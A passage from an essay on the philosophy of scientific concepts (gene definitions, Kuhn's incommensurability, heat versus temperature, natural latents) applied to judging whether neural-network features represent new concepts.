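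Gerstein and colleagues responded by defining a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". Suppose one protein comes from DNA segments 1 and 2, another from segments 2 and 3, and a working RNA molecule from segment 4. The proteins share segment 2, so segments 1, 2 and 3 form one gene and segment 4 forms another. The definition leaves out regulatory DNA, which controls when and where a product is made, and groups sequences by final product, not by transcript.

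The biochemistry blog Sandwalk (2007) defended an older definition, "a DNA sequence that is transcribed to produce a functional product". It seems to differ from Gerstein and colleagues' definition on introns, which are transcribed but do not encode the product. The two definitions may also lead to different gene counts when a protein comes from two separate transcripts, since Gerstein and colleagues can treat the scattered pieces as one gene. Both depend on function, so neither can be applied to an RNA whose function is unknown. When nobody has demonstrated a function, the official guidelines for naming human genes, as Gerstein and colleagues quote them, accept sequence, transcription or similarity to known genes as evidence.

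Neither definition has settled what a gene is. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins by saying that genetics has never had a generally accepted definition of the gene. The current version describes the concept as still changing but central to research. Biologists seem to use whichever definition suits the task, which is usually harmless until they try to count genes or compare results across fields.

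### One concept or two

Philosophers disagree about whether the gene of breeding experiments and the gene of molecular biology are the same thing. The dispute began over whether molecular biology could absorb classical genetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Schaffner thought it could, since classical genes could be identified with DNA sequences once the classical laws had been corrected. David Hull replied that the two fields' categories do not match one to one. Many different molecular mechanisms can make a character dominant, and the same mechanism can contribute to several classical patterns.

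Philip Kitcher gave the strongest argument for keeping the two sciences apart in 1984. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because chromosomes form pairs and each pair separates without regard to the others. Anything that paired and separated in this way would produce the same ratios, whatever it was made of. Adding the chemistry makes the explanation longer without improving it, and hides the reason why the ratios are so general. (Kitcher did not conclude that the word had simply changed its subject. He explained its continuity through its "reference potential", the range of ways in which speakers fix what it refers to.)

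Kenneth Waters defended the connection between classical and molecular genetics in papers of 1990 and 1994. Classical geneticists explained a difference between organisms by a difference in a gene. Molecular biology shows what the genetic difference is and how it causes the difference between the organisms, as with the wrinkled pea. It also explains processes that classical theory took for granted, such as how chromosomes exchange pieces.

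Waters also had an answer to split genes. He held that a gene is always a gene for a particular sequence in a particular product at a particular stage. The gene for the first RNA copy includes the introns, while the gene for the finished protein leaves them out. Biologists who seem to disagree about where a gene ends may therefore only be talking about different products.

Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz think that several concepts of the gene are in use. One is the gene as a factor that breeders infer from crosses. Another, which Gerstein and colleagues also discuss, is the "nominal gene", a sequence that researchers identify because it looks like known genes. A third is the set of sequences that a cell uses to make a product, which may be scattered across the genome. Griffiths and Stotz's best argument against treating these as one concept is that regulatory DNA can behave like a gene in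 crosses without coding for a product.

The ability to digest milk as an adult shows how this can happen. Many Europeans have it because of a single changed base about 14,000 bases from the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. The change is in an intron of a neighbouring gene. The ability is inherited much as Mendel's theory predicts, so by Johannsen's standard it marks a difference in a gene. But two people can differ in this ability even if their sequences for lactase and every other gene product are the same.

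They form the kind of pair that Padoa's method uses. The classical concept can't be defined by the sequences that code for products, because those sequences can be identical while the inherited difference remains. Waters has the better case on explanation, since molecular biology can explain such a difference and has explained this one. But explaining the classical gene in molecular terms doesn't make it the same category as the molecular gene, so Griffiths and Stotz have the better case on whether there is one concept.

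### What the gene implies for a verdict

Suppose a network trained on breeding records in 1909 had a unit that was active for some round peas but not for others that looked identical. Researchers could have found that seeds that activated the unit grew into plants with some wrinkled offspring, while the other round seeds grew into plants with none. They could have described the unit as "carries whatever makes peas wrinkled" and tested that description on new crosses. The unit would have been a new concept that they could describe well enough to apply.

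Nobody in 1909 could have explained the unit, because the explanation involves DNA, enzymes and starch. A researcher who asked only whether science could explain it would have called it a theory-requiring category. Both verdicts would have been reasonable, so we need to say whether a verdict is about applying a feature or explaining it. Each verdict also needs a date, because for someone who already knows Mendel's theory the unit is a composition, "round but carrying the wrinkled form".

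The gene suggests that a community need not wait for a law before naming an unfamiliar feature, although the entropy example might suggest that it should. Johannsen's word was useful because it committed geneticists to so little that they could keep it when Morgan's guess about proteins failed. A name such as "heredity protein" would have been wrong, and might have discouraged people from looking at DNA.

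A useful name can still cover several things. A network trained on a few thousand fruit flies might have had one unit for the classical gene, and retraining it on similar data would never have separated the units of function, mutation and exchange. Benzer could separate them because he had a different test for each and an organism in which the tests gave different results. Researchers who name a feature should record which test they used to decide where the name applies, so that others can tell which part of its meaning to keep if a new test gives a different result.

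## When old categories have to be redrawn

Some new categories conflict with a classification people already use, so anyone who adopts one has to give up or redraw an old category. This is the strongest kind of novelty a feature could have. Other new terms can be added without changing the old ones. Biologists could add terms such as "cistron" and go on saying "gene", and Clausius could add entropy without changing what "temperature" meant.

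### Kuhn's rule against overlapping kinds

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called this problem incommensurability. He noticed it while reading old scientific texts, in which some passages looked like nonsense until he recovered the older meanings of a few words. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he limits the problem to words for kinds of thing, such as "dog" or "planet". He holds that two kinds may not overlap unless one contains the other. "Dog" and "animal" can overlap because every dog is an animal, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. If people found a creature that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redesign part of their classification, not just add a word. This happened on a smaller scale with the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and makes milk.

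Ptolemaic astronomers counted seven planets: Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon. Copernicus counted six, leaving out the Sun and the Moon and adding the Earth. The two categories share five members, and neither contains the other. Kuhn concludes that nobody could express the content of "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's vocabulary.

When William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, the Copernican category of planet gave astronomers a reason to expect the new planet to orbit the Sun. A follower of Ptolemy could have listed Copernicus's six bodies and said that each orbits the Sun, but that list would have given no reason to expect the same of Uranus.

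The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls this kind of conflict taxonomic. It differs from methodological incommensurability, in which scientists disagree about how to compare theories because they give different weight to values such as scope.

Kuhn's rule that kinds can't partly overlap seems too strong as stated. "Pet" and "dog" are both words for kinds, and they overlap without trouble. The rule is more plausible for terms that people learn as alternatives, such as "dog" and "cat". It also doesn't apply to properties like "red", so a feature for red birds doesn't violate it. If an extracted feature partly overlaps with a known category, that alone doesn't show that any categories need to be redrawn.

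### Heat and temperature

Before the middle of the eighteenth century, people often used "heat" both for how hot something is and for how much heat it can give off. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey studied the records of a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence and argued that the group had a single concept for both.

A cup holds 250 g of water at 95 °C, and a bath holds 100 kg at 40 °C. The water in the cup is hotter, but in cooling to 0 °C it gives off only enough heat to melt about 0.3 kg of ice, while the bath water can melt about 50 kg. Someone with a single concept for both temperature and heat could say that either has more heat. Adding the word "temperature" without narrowing the meaning of "heat" would not help, because the old word would still cover both quantities.

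According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black arrived at the idea of specific heat in 1760, guided by two earlier experiments in which water and mercury had different heating effects. Suppose someone mixes 1 kg of mercury at 80 °C with 1 kg of water at 20 °C. The mixture settles at about 22 °C, so the mercury has cooled by 58 degrees and the water has warmed by only 2. If degrees measured amounts of heat, most of the heat would have disappeared. Black's idea was that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree:

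heat gained = mass × specific heat × rise in temperature

Mercury needs about a thirtieth as much heat as the same mass of water to warm by one degree. With that correction, the mercury loses as much heat as the water gains, about 8,100 joules. Black also found that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer, which makes no sense if heat and temperature are the same thing.

Heat and temperature are quantities, so Kuhn's rule about kinds does not strictly apply to them, but the conflict is similar. Under the old concept, people judged which object "has more heat" sometimes by the thermometer reading and sometimes by how much ice it melted. The new concepts of heat and temperature rank the cup and the bath in opposite orders.

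Conflict with old categories does not by itself determine the verdict on a new one. Amount of heat was a theory-requiring category, because measuring it by mixing substances relied on the law that the heat one substance loses equals the heat the other gains. The platypus also conflicted with an existing classification, but anyone could recognise one from a description.

### Grades of change

*Using conceptual spaces to exhibit conceptual continuity through scientific theory change* (Masterton, Zenker and Gärdenfors, 2016) describes five grades of change that Gärdenfors and Zenker had set out earlier. The paper represents the concepts behind a theory as a space with a dimension for each quality, such as mass or hue. An object is a point in the space, and objects that are close together are similar.

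Some dimensions are integral, meaning that an object can't have a value on one without having a value on the others. Length, width and height are integral, while mass and electric charge are separable. Psychologists can tell the two kinds apart by how people judge similarity. If two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another, the distance that best fits people's judgements is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for integral dimensions and 3 + 4 = 7 for separable ones.

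The table lists the grades from mildest to most severe. The last column gives the verdict that someone using the old vocabulary would most likely reach about a feature that tracked the new quantity.

| What scientists do | Example | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add or drop a law | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square | Composition |
| Make a dimension more or less important | Energy becomes central to mechanics | Composition |
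| Change the geometry of a dimension | Equal clock hours replace hours that varied with the season | Describable new concept |
| Regroup the dimensions | Space and time become spacetime | Theory-requiring category |
| Add or drop a dimension | Charge enters physics, or caloric leaves it | Usually a theory-requiring category |

The first two grades of change leave the conceptual framework as it was, and the other three alter it. In the earlier version, a change of scale, such as from Celsius to Kelvin, was the second grade. Masterton and colleagues widened this grade to cover any change of geometry and made it the third. They also suggest a sixth grade for quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle's position interferes with measuring its momentum.

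The grades match the verdicts only roughly, because the grades measure how much of the structure changes, not how hard the change is to understand. Introducing entropy could count as one of the milder changes, since its formula uses only heat and temperature, yet it was a theory-requiring category. Conversely, a new dimension can be easy to teach. If a device let people see the ultraviolet contrasts that many birds see, they could learn the new colours from examples. Black replaced one dimension with two, a change of the most severe grade, but he taught it to students with ordinary words and a few experiments.

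Zenker and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Modeling Diachronic Changes in Structuralism and in Conceptual Spaces*, conclude that incommensurability need not be a matter of how people represent concepts, since one can trace a framework's changes through its dimensions. This works well for a historian who knows both frameworks, but it is less help to someone who has only the old framework and has to notice that a dimension is missing.

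### Davidson on schemes that nobody could translate

In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of incommensurable conceptual schemes. If we could translate nothing that a group of people said, we would have no grounds for thinking that they were expressing unfamiliar concepts rather than just making noises. To recognise something as a language, we have to work out what some of it means, and so begin to translate it.

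Davidson thought that partial failures of translation couldn't show that people have different concepts either. We interpret other people by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings. If a neighbour says that whales are fish, he may have a false belief about whales, or he may use "fish" for anything that lives in the sea and swims. Davidson concluded that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

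Applied to networks, Davidson's argument suggests that nobody could tell a completely untranslatable feature from an artefact. But researchers have evidence his interpreter lacks, because the tests for artefacts mostly don't require interpreting the feature. A feature that passed them would still not be a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense, which requires that a learner acquire it.

The argument has less force against Kuhn because the failures of translation he describes are local, and the historian and the old text share most of their vocabulary. Kuhn also denies that understanding a language requires translating it, since children learn their first language without having another to translate it into. He points out that French has no sentence that is true in exactly the same cases as "the cat sat on the mat", because French uses different words (*tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*)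 for different kinds of floor covering. A French speaker can still learn the word "mat". Kuhn says this kind of learning "produces bilinguals, not translators", and bilinguals have to remember which community they are talking to.

If Kuhn is right, a feature could be hard to translate but easy to teach. Its best description could get a low score even when learning from examples gets a high one.

### Kitcher on "dephlogisticated air"

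Philip Kitcher developed his idea of reference potential partly in response to Kuhn. His main example was a gas that Joseph Priestley collected in 1774 by heating a red compound of mercury. Candles burned unusually brightly in the gas. Priestley believed that burning things released phlogiston into the air, so he thought the gas was air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb more. He called it "dephlogisticated air".

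Priestley made many true statements using the phrase "dephlogisticated air", even though phlogiston does not exist. Kitcher explains this by saying that the phrase referred in more than one way. When Priestley said that breathing dephlogisticated air had felt pleasant, he meant the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen. When he described it as what remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing. A modern reader can therefore translate his statements one at a time, using "oxygen" where he meant the gas in front of him.

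Kuhn replied that translating one of Priestley's terms differently from sentence to sentence is no longer translation in the strict sense. Priestley used the same term throughout and relied on it to reason from one statement to the next. If the translator writes "oxygen" in one sentence and "a substance that doesn't exist" in the next, the reader can't see why Priestley thought the second followed from the first.

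Both points seem right. Kitcher's method is enough for deciding which of Priestley's claims were true, but Kuhn's objection matters to someone who wants to follow Priestley's reasoning. Similarly, a researcher studying a network can check whether a unit's predictions are correct by translating case by case, but explaining how the network uses the unit in its other computations may require knowing why the unit groups together cases that people separate.

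Other philosophers rely on reference more generally. On causal theories of reference, the things a term applies to form part of its meaning, so part of the meaning can survive when the definition changes (McDowell, 2025). On such a view, "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry. Kuhn denies that the word always referred to H₂O.

### Fodor and Carey on learning a basic concept

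Kuhn assumes that people can acquire concepts they could not previously express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they cannot do this by learning. To learn a concept, he said, is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and test the hypothesis against examples. Someone learning "zorp", the invented word for a red bird on snow, has to consider the hypothesis that a zorp is a red bird on snow, which requires the concepts of red, bird and snow. For a basic concept, one with no parts, the only correct hypothesis uses the concept itself, so the learner must already have it. Basic concepts must therefore be innate or come from some process other than learning.

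The argument also casts doubt on the verdicts. If Fodor is right, anything people can learn is a combination of concepts they already have, and the only open question is how long the combination is.

Susan Carey replied with evidence from children. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. They first learn that "one" applies to single things, then learn "two" some months later, and then "three". Eventually they realise that each word in the list means one more than the word before it, and they can then count out any number they have a word for. Carey argues that at the start they had no concept of seven. The list gave them placeholders, words whose order they knew before they knew their meanings.

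She thinks scientists do something similar when they introduce several related terms together and fill in their meanings through analogies, experiments and laws. This resembles Lewis's way of defining new terms by their places in a theory. It also fits the case of heat and temperature, since nobody could define either precisely while treating the two as the same thing. Carey and her colleagues found a comparable change in children's ideas of matter. Younger children often fail to separate weight from density, and many say a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing.

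Fodor's side can reply that a child must already be able to think "one more" to see that each number word means one more than the last, so the new concept may be built from old ones. But Carey's account explains why the step takes children so long and why a memorised list helps, which Fodor's does not.

The dispute depends largely on whether all learning is hypothesis testing. Training a neural network is a possible counterexample, because it adjusts the network's weights a little at a time without any explicit hypothesis. Fodor could reply that the network's design already fixes which patterns it can represent. But being able to represent a pattern after training is much less than already having the concept before training. Even if every learnable concept were in principle a combination of innate ones, the combination could be far too long to count as a composition by the standard used for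 features.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent uses to explain what it observes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

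- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

For example, someone chooses at random between a pack of cards with red backs and a pack with blue backs, draws a card, returns it, shuffles and draws again. Each observation is the back and face of one card. The colour of the pack is a natural latent because either card is enough to identify it and, once it is known, seeing the first card doesn't help predict the second.

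The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. If Bob's latent explains all the connection between the cards, it must determine the colour of the pack. Suppose one of its values left the colour uncertain, with a 70% chance of red. By mediation, the backs of the two cards would then be independent, and they would differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of such cases. But they never differ, so no value can leave the colour uncertain. Bob's latent may also contain other information, such as whether the first card is a heart.

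Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, she has no guarantee that Bob has an equivalent latent. Suppose she has two coins that look alike, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. She picks one at random and flips it twice. Her latent is which coin she picked, and one flip isn't enough to identify it with certainty. Bob ignores the coins and uses the result of the first flip as his latent, with the rule that the second flip matches the first 82% of the time. Both give two heads a probability of 41%, and they agree on every other outcome. Yet Bob's latent identifies Alice's coin only 90% of the time, so he has no latent equivalent to hers.

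If each observation were 1,000 flips instead of one, either observation would identify the coin almost perfectly, and Alice's concept would translate. The theorems allow for such small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

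The colour would fail mediation if the backs of the cards also had a pattern that varied from pack to pack, because the colour would no longer explain everything the cards have in common. Bob's full explanation would still determine the colour, but Alice's explanation would leave out the pattern.

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any fair-sized portion gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant portions are almost independent. By contrast, the amount of heat in a portion depends on the portion's size. This is one reason separating temperature from heat was a good way to redraw the old category.

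Suppose a network's feature satisfies redundancy for two observations, but human concepts don't determine it. If people and the network make the same predictions about those observations, the theorem implies that human concepts leave some of the connection between the observations unexplained. Researchers could therefore check a claim of novelty by looking for that unexplained connection directly, without first interpreting the feature.

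However, the guarantee requires the agents to make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same parts. Scientists on either side of a major change often disagree about both. The theorem also shows only that a function from one latent to the other exists, and that function might be an enormous table that people could not use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

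### What redrawing would look like in a feature

Votsis's *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers revise features. He uses "feature" for the variables in a network's model, including its inputs. Scientists drop concepts that refer to nothing, change which things a concept covers, split and merge concepts, and introduce new ones, often by looking for a hidden common cause of things that vary together. Astronomers found Neptune this way, but they also proposed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

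Votsis borrows Carey's terms "differentiation", for splitting a concept, and "integration", for merging concepts. Galileo differentiated speed into average and instantaneous velocity, and integrated Aristotle's "natural" and "violent" motion into a single concept. The old category of wandering stars went through both processes. It split into planets, satellites and stars, and the Sun then joined the fixed stars.

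If a broad autoencoder feature such as "programming" splits into narrower ones, that alone would be weak evidence that an old category has been redrawn, because the narrower features fit within the broad one. Redrawing would require a feature that covers only part of an old category, along with something outside it.

Suppose a network trained on the motions of the solar system had a unit that was active for Copernicus's six planets. A test based on Ptolemy's vocabulary could describe it as "planets, except the Sun and the Moon, plus the Earth". That description is short enough to pass for a combination of old concepts, but it doesn't explain the exceptions. Looking for laws does. For each of the six planets, the square of its orbital period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. For Mars, 1.881² and 1.524³ are both about 3.54. If the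 Moon's orbit around the Earth followed the same formula, a month would last little more than an hour. A law that holds across the new category but not the old one is a better sign that the category has been redrawn than the partial overlap between the two.

Votsis doubts that features can be empty in the way "phlogiston" was, because a feature is by definition measurable. He accepts that people can be wrong about what a feature measures, as with a unit that seemed to track caloric. He notes that engineers usually reshape features to preserve the variation in their data, and suggests they could instead deliberately widen or narrow the set of things a feature covers, as scientists do with concepts. He calls these methods "feature expansion" and "feature contraction" but does not test them.

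Researchers could judge an extracted feature in the same way, by moving doubtful cases across the boundary of the known concept one at a time and checking whether the revised concept fits the unit better and supports more accurate predictions. With enough adjustments, some boundary will always fit the cases already collected, so the revised concept would also have to work for new ones. The redrawn concept of a planet worked for Uranus, which nobody had in mind when drawing the boundary. Uranus is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 84 years to go round it. The cube of the first number is within 1% of the square of the second, as Kepler's third law predicts.
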